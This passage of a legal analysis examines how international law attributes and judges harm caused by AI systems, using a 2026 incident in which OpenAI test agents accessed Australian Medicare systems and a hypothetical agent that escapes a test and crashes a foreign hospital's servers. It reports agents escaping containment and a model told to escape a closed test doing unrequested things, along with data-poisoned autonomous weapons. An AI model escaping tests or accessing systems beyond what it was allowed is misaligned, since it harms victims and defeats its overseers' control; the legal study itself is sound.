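Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state can be responsible only if human conduct caused or helped to cause a breach. With many AI systems, she looks for that conduct in decisions made above the operator's level. An air defence system in automatic mode, for instance, may fire before its operator has time to understand what is happening, so being able to press an abort button gives the operator little real influence. Boutin therefore relies on the decisions of the people who set the system's limits and chose to deploy it. She reasons similarly about software that recommends targets faster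 than anyone can check them.

The hospital agent fits this analysis well. It ran without supervision after the engineers started it, but they had chosen the model, set the task and left the connection open.

Boutin is less sure about hypothetical systems, "perhaps sentient", that might evolve beyond human control, because she thinks their link to human conduct could become too weak. She suggests that such a system could itself count as acting under the state's direction or control, and she concludes that state responsibility has no "responsibility gap". But she calls this solution problematic because it treats machines as independent agents, and she would prefer to keep people in control. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) overstates her position when it concludes that she absolves the state once a system is fully autonomous.

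In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) objects more fundamentally that attribution does not require the causal link Boutin looks for. She relies on the International Law Commission's separation of attribution from factual causation, which she traces to Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the attribution rules. On this view, a soldier's conduct is the state's because the soldier is performing a state function. The weapon is only a tool, so if a state's armed forces attack with an autonomous weapon, the attack is an act of the state even when the weapon hits something nobody intended to hit.

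Gaeta also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an automatic air defence system is enough to link its acts to the state, it is hard to see why the decision to deploy a more independent system would not be. This criticism seems right, because the decision to release a system becomes more significant as the system becomes less predictable.

Gaeta's argument is strongest in war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A military attack is also an act in itself, so a stray missile is still part of an attack that the state launched. State A's agency launched a test, not an attack, and no equivalent of the protocol applies. Gaeta nonetheless extends her reasoning to any intelligent system that a state's own people deploy. If a court agreed, State A could still argue that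 it never attacked a hospital, but only when the court considered whether State A had broken an obligation.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar result with a different example. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee an armed group at night and approach a foreign army's base. A fully autonomous defence system identifies them as attackers and fires without human approval. Pacholska argues that, under present law, the commander's decision to use the system is enough to make the attack an act of the state, because the commander is an organ of the state. On this view, the victims' side does not have to prove that he was culpable or that his decision caused the deaths.

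Pacholska then proposes that states could treat a future weapon as a state agent if it could alter its own rules of operation beyond a set framework. Attribution would then no longer depend on the commander. She thinks it would be unfair for a commander to face military justice after deploying a properly tested weapon in conditions like those of the test. She builds on a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. She sees nothing in that definition that would prevent extending it to objects.

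Pacholska says this is a proposal, not existing law. The word "person" in the court's definition is an obvious obstacle to it. Her concern about fairness is also not a strong reason to change the attribution rules, because a state can be responsible for a commander's conduct without anyone punishing the commander. A military court would still have to decide separately whether he had done anything wrong.

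Haataja examines computer operations, which are closer to the hospital case. One of his examples is Mayhem, a program that defended its own server and attacked others in a competition. Its strategic decisions often surprised its developers. He still regards such programs as tools, because people set their goals and decide to use them. When an official uses one, Haataja asks whether the official acted with apparent authority, not whether the program did what the official expected.

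Verfassungsblog describes Haataja and Pacholska as supporters of reading the Articles to include AI systems themselves, and criticizes both for giving no legal basis for this. Haataja's analysis of Articles 4, 5 and 8 doesn't need that reading, because it treats the program as a tool.

His claim that people determine a program's behaviour in advance, and that the code enforces that behaviour, is out of date, because nobody wrote out the steps that OpenAI's agents took against Hugging Face. This does not undermine his conclusion, since attribution still depends on who used the system and in what capacity.

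### Whether Article 7 can apply to software

State B might argue that the agent itself exceeded its authority, and that Article 7 therefore makes the break-in State A's act. The wording of Article 7 does not favor this argument, because it refers to organs, and to persons or entities with governmental authority. Jaemin Lee, whose work Verfassungsblog discusses, suggests that an "organ" or "entity" could include an AI system to which a state has delegated power. Boutin, however, finds that the entities mentioned in the Articles consist of people. State A could perhaps pass a law that made an AI system one of its organs, because Article 4 refers to a state's internal law. Without such a law, State B's argument has little support.

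If the agent is a tool, State B does not need this argument. A police dog has no authority to exceed, so if it bites the wrong person, it is enough for attribution that the officer was doing police work. Similarly, if State A's engineers were doing the agency's work when they launched the agent, the fact that the agent went beyond the test does not affect attribution. Article 7 would matter only if one of the engineers had disobeyed the director.

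Treating the agent as a separate actor could leave victims worse off. Boutin suggests that Article 7 might help where a fully autonomous system acts under state control within Article 8. Gaeta replies that Article 7 does not extend to Article 8, and the text supports her. On Boutin's approach, State A could therefore argue that an act clearly beyond the system's instructions was not attributable to it, an argument it could not make about a tool. Pacholska's proposal avoids this problem because she would place autonomous weapons alongside organs in Article 4, where Article 7 applies.

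A new treaty could create the same difficulty. Nayak and colleagues accept that Article 4 already covers an autonomous cyber weapon that a state organ uses. They propose a treaty clause that would make a state responsible for harm from the weapon's actions "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". A state could avoid responsibility by proving both that the action fell outside the weapon's programmed parameters and that the weapon had scored above a threshold for human control.

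The second condition would be very hard to meet. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the proposed threshold for wholly civilian targets, such as hospitals, is 0.98. Even the well-governed system that Nayak and colleagues invent for comparison scores 0.91. The opening words of the clause are a bigger concern. A state could argue that they do not cover a weapon that strayed outside its authorisation. That reading would give victims less protection than the existing rule on state organs does.

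### Which cases are settled

In the table, "settled" means that the text of the Articles and the existing cases leave little room for argument, not that an international court has decided a case about an AI agent.

| Who ran the agent | Main rule | Is the break-in State A's act? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's agency | Article 4 | Yes | Largely settled, though scholars give different reasons |
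| An agency engineer who disobeyed orders at work | Articles 4 and 7 | Yes | As settled as the case above, because disobedience is no defence |
| An agency engineer acting for private gain | Article 7 | No | The rule is settled, but the facts may be hard to prove |
| A contractor using legal powers to defend government networks | Articles 5 and 7 | Probably | The rule is settled, but its application depends on the powers |
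| A contractor whose test the agency planned and could stop | Article 8 | Possibly | Unsettled, because the break-in may be clearly beyond the test |
| A firm that sells to State A or holds its licence | Articles 5 and 8 | No | Settled, unless State A controlled the specific operation or gave the firm public powers |
| A private firm whose intrusion State A later takes over | Article 11 | Yes, as far as State A adopted it | The rule is settled, but the extent of adoption may be disputed |
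| State A's agency, using a future system beyond human control | Article 4 | Probably, through the decision to deploy it | Unsettled |

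## Deciding whether a state broke its obligations through its own AI system

After State B proves that the break-in at its hospital was State A's act, it still has to prove that the act breached an obligation. State A will probably answer that nobody meant any harm, but whether that helps depends on the obligation.

### How much fault matters

Under the ILC Articles, the role of intent, knowledge or carelessness depends on the obligation in question. The International Law Commission did not set even a presumption in favour of one standard.

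Some obligations require a state to achieve a result. If a treaty requires each party to enact a uniform law, a state that fails to enact it is in breach even if its ministers tried hard to do so. Other obligations, including due diligence, require effort. For example, the European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully, but that they cannot guarantee it.

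A few obligations depend on the state's purpose. The rule against intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other may decide freely, such as its elections or foreign policy. On the usual view, coercion means trying to make the other state do something or stop doing it.

The line between duties of result and duties of effort is less sharp than it sounds. In *Colozza* (1985), an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial he knew nothing about. The European Court of Human Rights said the right to a fair hearing required a result, but it then looked at what more Italy could have done. An adviser should therefore check how courts have applied a rule rather than rely on its label.

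### An agent in a foreign hospital's network

States want AI agents for real cyber operations as well as for tests. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* notes that Australia is already investing in them. Suppose State A's agency sends an AI agent to shut down a criminal gang's servers in State C. The gang has hidden some of its tools in the network of the hospital in State B. The agent follows the tools there and crashes the hospital's servers, with the same results as before.

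State B would probably lose a claim under the rule against intervention. State A's agency wanted nothing from State B, so it was not coercing anyone there.

The ban on the use of force looks like a more promising basis for State B's claim, but one injury and a two-day outage are at the low end of the harm that might qualify, and the accusation would be very grave. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, reports that several states, including Australia, Estonia, France and the United States, judge a cyber operation mainly by its consequences. Injury and severe disruption of critical infrastructure may be enough for these states, which rarely ask for proof that anyone intended them.

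Most cyber operations fall short of force and do not fit the rule against intervention well either, as Corn and Taylor point out in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017). Many claims therefore depend on whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules. Schmitt and Vihul's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017) treats it as a rule, and a prominent one. Spector's *In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* (2017) responds to critics of that view, who point out that the UN Charter mentions a state's territorial integrity but prohibits only the threat or use of force against it.

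Governments also disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber operations. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty for them. France said in 2019 that a state which penetrates French computer systems breaches French sovereignty.

Even if the rule is accepted, Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) found it unclear whether every unauthorised intrusion is a breach or only those whose effects reach some threshold. The hospital case would probably pass a threshold, because the servers stopped working and a person was injured. An intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal might not, even if a state had carried it out, because the agent left a small test file and did no known damage.

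If a court applied a rule of sovereignty, State A's lack of intent would not help it much, since the usual versions of the rule do not require intent. Its better argument would be that nobody could have foreseen the agent's detour. But Stuxnet, malware reportedly designed to attack specific industrial control systems, spread far beyond them, and Marques regards such spread as a foreseeable risk of this type of weapon.

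Marques sees international law moving towards effects, causation and foreseeability, because an opaque AI system may leave no human intention to find. This describes the law on the use of force fairly well, but the rule against intervention still requires coercion. Foreseeability also depends partly on fault, because a court that asks what a state should have expected is judging how careful it was. A state that took good care can cite that care in its defence.

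### A false alarm and a real attack

In the second case, an AI system that watches State A's skies mistakenly reports missiles coming from State B. State A's commanders believe the report and bomb the supposed launch site.

The UN Charter bans the use of force but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, State A is in breach because no attack occurred. On a looser reading, State A can still claim self-defence if its mistake was reasonable.

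State practice gives the softer reading some support. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and other states, including the United Kingdom, France and Brazil, seemed to agree. The International Court of Justice never ruled on the point, because Iran and the United States settled the case in 1996. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, the question is also whether the state reasonably concluded that an attack was under way, given what it knew at the time.

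Marko Milanovic would tentatively excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, but only if it was made in an on-the-spot reaction with no time to deliberate. The excuse would not cover State A's commanders if they had an hour to compare the AI warning system's report with radar and did not do so.

This test is harder to apply when no commander makes the decision. Scholars have explored the problem using three scenarios involving armed underwater vehicles that fire without human approval.

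- **Flawed system.** A state puts its vehicles through the military's standard tests and sends them to sea. They mistake two foreign warships, which are lawfully passing through its waters, for attackers and sink them.
- **Poisoned system.** A rival corrupts the data on which the vehicles train, or hacks them later. They mistake a neighbour's cruise ship with 1,000 passengers for a naval vessel about to attack, and fire missiles at the ship and at a naval centre on the neighbour's territory.
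- **Competitive systems.** Two states' fleets meet. One uses sonar to inspect the other, which jams it. The first fleet treats jamming as hostile and fires warning shots, and the second replies with missiles and sinks it. Neither state had planned for such a meeting.

Under the proposed standard, a state would have to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. It would need good training data, realistic testing and a thorough legal review of the weapon. More controversially, the state would also have to demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers attack the system and test it against an opposing AI system. If states think these extra checks go beyond what is reasonable, then under the proposal they should adopt a higher standard, "abundance of caution", that requires the checks.

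| Scenario | Reasonable care without the extra checks | With the extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Possibly no breach, if the state can show sound testing and an honest mistake | Probably a breach, because the checks should have exposed the fault |
| Poisoned before testing | Probably a breach, because good security and tests should have caught it | Probably a breach |
| Poisoned after testing | Possibly no breach, if security was reasonable | Probably a breach, unless security was very strong and the attacker's skill unforeseeable |
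| Competitive | Probably a breach by both states, because they should have expected to meet other fleets | A clearer breach by both |

The deploying state would bear the burden of showing that it acted reasonably, which makes sense because it holds the test records. In the poisoning scenario, the rival may also be responsible, particularly if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire on someone.

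This proposal rests on very little state practice, and no court has applied it to an AI system. Its practical advantage is that it sets out what a defence ministry should do before deployment. The strict reading of the Charter gives the victim a simpler claim but offers no guidance on how to test a system.

### Mistakes in the law of armed conflict

Once an armed conflict has begun, a different set of rules governs each attack. For example, forces must distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions. A common test in courts and military manuals is what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. Many scholars conclude that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not a breach. A few have proposed strict responsibility for serious violations, but states have not accepted it.

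People made such mistakes long before autonomous weapons existed. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines American strikes that officials later described as mistakes. One of them, a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children in his family. According to the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's summary of a lecture on the same research, some errors are the predictable result of a military system that learns too little from earlier errors. If so, calling a strike a mistake does not show that the mistake was reasonable.

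Pacholska argues that AI exposes weaknesses the law of armed conflict already had, including its unclear treatment of mistakes. In her example of the villagers with machetes, the commander's decision makes the shooting an act of the state. The difficult question is then whether shooting civilians mistaken for attackers breaks the rule against attacking civilians, and lawyers would have to ask the same question if a frightened sentry had fired.

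She seems right about the source of the gap, but AI changes where a court would look for the mistake. A court can judge the sentry on what he saw that night. With an autonomous weapon, most of the relevant decisions come months earlier, when officials choose the training data and decide that the test results are good enough. A test might show that a weapon recognises lawful targets 80% of the time, but the law sets no minimum rate.

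### Force majeure

A state that has broken an obligation can still plead that events left it no choice. Under Article 23 of the ILC Articles, force majeure excuses a breach if

1. an irresistible force or an unforeseen event
2. beyond the state's control
3. made it materially impossible to perform the obligation.

The plea of force majeure fails if the situation was due to the state's own conduct, or if the state had assumed the risk. A typical case in which it succeeds is a storm forcing a military aircraft into foreign airspace.

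Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, applies each step of the force majeure test to autonomous weapons and concludes that the plea should always fail. She is probably right about most malfunctions, though her argument is stronger at some steps than at others.

An event is not "unforeseen" if it was easily foreseeable. Albader argues that when a semi-autonomous gun killed and wounded South African soldiers in 2007, it put every state on notice that such weapons malfunction. The incidents of 2026 gave states much more direct notice that agents can escape from tests. An irresistible force is one that the state could not avoid or oppose by its own means, so an agent does not qualify if closing an internet connection would have stopped it.

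Albader reasons that a malfunction is never beyond a state's control because the state chose to deploy the weapon. That reasoning is too broad, because a state also chooses to fly an aircraft that is caught in a storm. It is better to distinguish the two by their source, since a malfunction arises in the state's own equipment while a storm comes from outside. A hijacked system is the hardest case because the interference comes from outside but acts through the state's equipment. Albader would refuse the plea there too, because hacking is a well-known risk. Marques, discussing causation, similarly treats known methods such as data poisoning as foreseeable, but he makes an exception for manipulation so sophisticated or unprecedented that nobody could reasonably have anticipated it.

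Material impossibility is a strict test. When France pleaded force majeure in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, the tribunal required absolute impossibility and held that greater difficulty in performing an obligation was not enough. State A could have kept its agent out of the hospital's network by confining it or not launching it. If State A replies that it could no longer stop the agent once it was running, the next question is whose conduct caused that loss of control.

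Neglect defeats the plea even when the injury is an accident. In 1906, French sailors at rifle practice on a warship near the Chinese harbour of Chefoo mortally wounded an officer on a passing American ship. The United States argued that this could only have happened through a lack of proper precaution, and obtained reparation. The original hospital case also involved an exercise, a poor barrier and a victim who had nothing to do with the exercise. However, under the commentary to Article 23, the state's contribution must be substantial for the plea to be excluded. If State A's agency had sealed its test properly and the agent had escaped through a flaw unknown to any expert, the plea would be harder to exclude.

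Albader relies most on assumption of risk. She argues that a state accepts the risk of malfunction or hijacking when it deploys an autonomous weapon, and compares this with the no-fault rule in the Space Liability Convention. But the commentary requires a state to accept the risk unequivocally, and towards the states to which it owes the obligation. Launching an agent without telling State B hardly meets that requirement. The space comparison may even help State A, because states accepted that risk in a treaty and have made no such treaty for AI. State B would do better to rely on foreseeability and neglect.

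A state that knowingly deploys an unpredictable AI system has difficulty arguing that it could not foresee the harm. If it stresses that nobody could predict the system's behaviour, it also admits that it should have expected something to go wrong.

State A might have to pay even if its plea succeeded. Article 27 does not settle whether a state that relies on such an excuse must compensate for material loss, and the states concerned would have to negotiate the amount.

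### Cessation and reparation

If State A has no excuse, its duties arise at once, without any demand from State B. If the breach is continuing, State A must first end it. For an AI agent, this would mean stopping every running copy, closing the access it opened and deleting the passwords it collected.

State A may also have to promise that the breach will not happen again. After Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea in 1904, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats, Britain asked for security against any recurrence. State B could similarly ask State A to test agents only on isolated machines. State B might not get that specific measure, since the International Court of Justice, in the *LaGrand* case, let the United States choose how to prevent further breaches.

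State A must then make full reparation, which means restoring, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without the breach and paying for what it can't restore. Suppose the hospital spends $300,000 rebuilding its servers and $200,000 on investigators, and loses $900,000 from postponed operations. The patient's care, lost earnings and suffering come to another $1.6 million. State B could claim $3 million on behalf of the hospital and the patient. If the hospital had a working backup and unreasonably left it switched off on the second day, adding $400,000 to its losses, the claim would fall to $2.6 million.

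State A could not reduce the compensation it owes by blaming a software company whose faulty product let the agent in. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay Britain's claim in full, although the court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. State A would not have to compensate for losses too remote from the break-in or pay punitive damages.

A breach that causes no financial loss can still call for satisfaction, such as a formal apology. The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal found that France had injured New Zealand's dignity and prestige without causing such loss. If State A's agent had entered the hospital's network without damaging anything, State B could ask for an apology on the same basis, provided the court accepted that the entry itself was a breach.

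## Judging whether a state did enough to prevent harm by a private firm's AI

If a private firm ran the test that crashed the hospital's servers, and State A had no effective control over the operation, the break-in is not State A's act. State B can still complain that State A failed to prevent it, for example because its parliament passed no rules on testing or its regulator ignored a warning. The dispute is then about how much State A should have done.

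### How courts built the duty

A privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide into the American state of Washington, where it damaged crops and trees. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It ordered Canada to pay for the damage and limited the smelter's future emissions. However, Canada had already signed a treaty that largely took its responsibility for granted, so the tribunal did not need to ask how careful Canada had been.

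In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice stated a more general rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The court inferred that Albania knew about the mines because it had kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts could hardly have missed ships laying mines nearby. The court said that Albania's control of the territory did not in itself prove this knowledge. State A probably cannot observe a firm's internal tests as closely, unless its officials inspect them or the firm has to report them.

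*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill that a private company had built in Uruguay, on a river that forms the border with Argentina. The International Court of Justice said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules and exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. If a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, its environmental impact must be assessed first.

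Argentina won only part of that case. Uruguay had authorised the works without properly informing Argentina, but Argentina could not prove that the mill had polluted the river in breach of the two countries' treaty. The court declared that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but awarded no money.

In July 2025 the court applied the duty to greenhouse gases, in an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested. It called the standard of due diligence stringent because the threat is serious. It said a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. This helps State B, because a failure to regulate can itself be the breach. However, advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one is about the environment.

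### What State B would have to prove

The cases suggest four elements:

1. State A had jurisdiction or control over the activity.
2. It knew, or should have known, of the danger.
3. The activity carried a risk of significant harm to another state.
4. State A failed to take measures that were reasonable in light of its capacity.

State A should have little difficulty establishing jurisdiction if the firm has its headquarters and staff there. It could still regulate the firm if the firm rented servers in a third country, although that country might then have a duty of its own.

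Knowledge is harder to assess, because the cases differ on what a state has to know. *Corfu Channel* concerned knowledge of specific mines in one strait. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the court said that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will occur. If State B must prove that officials knew about this agent's break-in, it will nearly always lose, because the firm itself may not notice for weeks. It has a much better chance if knowledge of the general risk is enough.

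The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders, which are separate from the ILC Articles, help with the third element. Under their commentary, "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. Risk depends on both the probability of an accident and the size of its consequences, so a small chance of a disaster can count as a relevant risk.

That way of measuring risk suits AI testing. Suppose firms in State A run 5,000 tests a year with the usual safeguards off, and an agent escapes in one test in 1,000. Nobody can say which agent will escape or where it will go, but State A should expect about five escapes a year. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, warns that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm but not for the "perhaps unpredictable actions" of agents. This seems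 too pessimistic about the home state's duty, because a government regulates testing as an activity and can foresee that some tests will go wrong without foreseeing which ones.

State A would certainly point out that the same articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. If a crashed server delays a patient's treatment, the resulting harm arguably qualifies, but harm from an agent that only copies files probably does not.

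How much a state can reasonably be expected to do depends on its resources. A rich country with many AI firms should be able to hire inspectors who understand the tests, while a small country with a single data centre may have to rely on the firm's reports. Neither has to guarantee that no AI system escapes.

State B may prove all four elements and still receive no compensation. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its best efforts would have failed anyway. But the court awarded no compensation because it was not sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its duty. State B should therefore identify a specific measure that would have kept the agent out of the hospital, such as a compulsory check of the test network.

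### The seabed opinion of 2011

A firm can cause great damage even when its home state has done everything required of it. The clearest judicial answer on who must then pay concerns deep-sea mining.

A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with roughly 10,000 people, sponsored one such company and then worried that an accident could cost more than the country could afford. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority, which manages this mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for legal advice. The Chamber gave its opinion in February 2011.

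The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a sponsoring state to "ensure" that its contractor follows the rules. The chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence, which means the state must make the best possible efforts but does not have to secure compliance in every case. The state must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, and it cannot rely on a contract with the company instead.

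The chamber also said that measures once considered diligent may become inadequate as scientific or technological knowledge grows, and that riskier activities require more care. It applied the same general standard to rich and poor sponsoring states, because otherwise companies might register in states "of convenience" to escape strict rules. An AI firm could similarly avoid strict rules by moving its tests to a country with little oversight.

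Sponsoring states also have some direct duties, such as applying a precautionary approach and making sure that victims can seek compensation in their courts.

A sponsoring state is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. The chamber refused to presume that a state's failure caused the damage. A state that took all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage its contractor caused.

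Suppose a mining company causes damage of $50 million but can pay only $20 million.

| What the sponsoring state did | State pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Took all the required measures | $0 | $30 million |
| Skipped inspections that would have prevented the accident | $30 million | $0 |
| Skipped inspections, but no inspection would have found the fault | $0 | $30 million |

The chamber acknowledged this gap. It concluded that the convention did not require the sponsoring state to cover what the contractor could not pay. It also noted that the International Law Commission's work on harm from lawful activities had not yet produced a rule making states liable for such harm. It suggested that the Seabed Authority might set up a trust fund for damage that nobody else covers.

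A victim of an AI agent is probably in a weaker legal position than a victim of seabed mining. The chamber was interpreting a detailed treaty under which a state chooses to sponsor a particular company and an international body supervises the work. AI firms need no state sponsor, and no treaty obliges their home states to give foreign victims a way to claim compensation. It is hard to see why State A would owe more for an AI firm under customary international law than a sponsoring state owes under the seabed treaty.

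### Whether the duty applies in cyberspace

State A may also argue that there is no binding duty of due diligence for computer networks.

Under the rules in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state must exercise due diligence not to let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. If the state knows or should know about such an operation, it must take all feasible measures to end it.

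But most of the manual's experts rejected a general duty to prevent such operations or to monitor networks for them. In their view, the duty starts when an operation is under way or someone is about to launch it. This might work against a criminal gang that attacks for months from the same servers, but it does little about an agent that escapes overnight, crashes a hospital's systems and stops before any official hears of it. On this reading, State A could comply with the rule without having any law on testing.

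In 2015 a UN group of government experts addressed the same subject in a voluntary norm, which says that states "should not knowingly allow" the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of information technology. The norm is weak for State B because it is not binding and because a private firm's break-in is not strictly an internationally wrongful act, which only states and international organisations can commit. A later group explained in 2021 that a state notified of such an act should take reasonable steps against it, but that nobody expects states to monitor everything on their networks.

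Governments disagree about whether international law obliges them to exercise due diligence in cyberspace. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) records that Finland, France and the Netherlands have each called it both a principle and an obligation. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced a specific cyber obligation existed, and Israel expressed similar doubts that year. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that states' description of the duty as a non-binding norm suggested it was not yet customary law. The United States has not publicly accepted a binding duty.

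Australia's position matters most for the Medicare breach. In 2017 it said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to stop it. It added that a state might not be able to prevent all malicious use of its networks. Australia would have trouble holding another government to a much stricter standard.

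Coco and Dias think the argument over how to label due diligence is beside the point. They describe due diligence as a standard of conduct found in a "patchwork" of different obligations, so a lawyer should ask what each obligation requires. They also stress that international obligations generally apply whatever technology is involved. If a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others, it would need a reason to exempt harm done by software.

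That is a good answer to the British argument about *Corfu Channel*. The judgment did not depend on the danger being a mine, and a government that knows an AI agent on its territory is attacking a foreign hospital should surely have to act. The answer is weaker for rules that apply before anything goes wrong, such as compulsory testing standards. Those rules draw mainly on environmental law, and states that accept a duty to inspect smelters have not necessarily accepted a duty to inspect AI laboratories.

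### What due diligence might require for AI

Coco and Dias rely on two general obligations. One is the *Corfu Channel* principle, which they read as requiring states to take all necessary steps against harmful acts that they know, or should know, come from their territory. It covers acts by private parties, even if those acts are not internationally wrongful, and so avoids the difficulty with the UN norm. The other is the no-harm principle that grew out of *Trail Smelter*. Human rights law and the law of armed conflict add narrower duties.

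They then propose measures that states may have to take, including impact assessments, testing and training, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. A home state could turn these into fairly ordinary rules for AI firms. For instance, before a firm tests an agent with its safeguards off, it would have to write down what the agent could reach if it got out, have someone check the network, and assign a person to watch the test and stop it if necessary.

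Coco and Dias wrote their chapter in 2021, before test agents started breaking into other organisations, and focused more on dangers such as election disinformation and autonomous weapons. Just Security takes a similar view of AI agents specifically, but says only that international law "arguably" imposes this duty. The duty would cover harm to foreign governments, companies and individuals, whether caused by malfunction or misuse. The caution in "arguably" seems right, since no court has yet applied due diligence to an AI system.

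### What Australia did about the Medicare breach

Australia's public response was aimed at OpenAI. Prime Minister Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He also gave a stronger warning, that the company would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*). An inquiry would also consider whether prosecutors could charge the company (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*).

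According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said a taskforce would investigate whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether that law was still suitable. OpenAI apologised four days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and said it should have handled its response better.

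By November, discussion of legal consequences had mostly shifted to plans for new laws. Information Age reported that a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The government accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law. One suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose AI model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. This would give firms a duty under criminal law similar to the due diligence duty of states.

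Neither Australia nor any other state affected by the incidents of 2026 appears to have made a claim against the United States or publicly accused it of breaching international law. This is only weak evidence about the merits of such a claim. Whatever its lawyers thought, Australia had good reasons to avoid a legal dispute, because it relies on the United States for its defence and a company was willing to apologise.

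### Whether a claim over the breach could have succeeded

The breach was odd because it was hostile but unintended, as the title of the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* (2026) suggests. The lack of intent would not have decided a claim against the United States, however, because due diligence concerns the care the American government took, not what OpenAI or its agent intended.

Jurisdiction would have been the simplest element. OpenAI is an American company based in San Francisco, so the United States could regulate its tests wherever the servers were.

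Australia could hardly have shown that American officials knew about the intrusion at the time. OpenAI did not find it until August, and nothing published suggests that the government knew earlier. Australia would have had to rely on their knowledge of the general risk, and there was much less public evidence of that risk in June than later in the summer.

There had been some warning, because Anthropic had already described how Claude Mythos Preview, told to escape from a closed test, went on to do things that nobody had requested. The official Australian review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) remarks that such incidents "were warnings months ago". Australia could argue that a government with so many leading AI companies should have been asking how they contained their tests. The United States would reply that a regulator could learn little from a model that escapes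 on instruction about an agent that is looking up medical spending. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court could accept either one.

The official warnings that can be dated came slightly too late. On 24 June, days after the breach, RIMPA (2026), an association for records managers, discussed a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The warning concerned AI-driven threats in general rather than companies' own test agents.

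Australia would probably have failed to show that the harm was serious enough, because American lawyers would have quoted its own government. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics. Albanese said in November that the direct implications were minor, and PM&C found that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's readiness.

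A few weeks of investigation and a small test file are a weak example of significant harm. Australia could have pointed out that the agent had gained the ability to write files to a government server. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) emphasises this access and the work officials had to do afterwards. The investigation cost money, but the access mainly shows that something worse could have happened, and under Article 14 of the ILC Articles a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs.

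Some precautions that the United States could have required would not have helped, such as a rule that dangerous tests must run without an internet connection, because the agent's task was to do research online. A rule that someone must monitor such agents while they run looks more useful. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and a good alarm might have stopped it then.

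The United States could have cited California's law on reporting AI incidents as one of its measures, but that law probably did not cover the breach.

### A similar incident after the warnings

Suppose that in early 2027 another American company's test agent breaks into an Australian hospital and crashes its servers for two days, injuring a patient.

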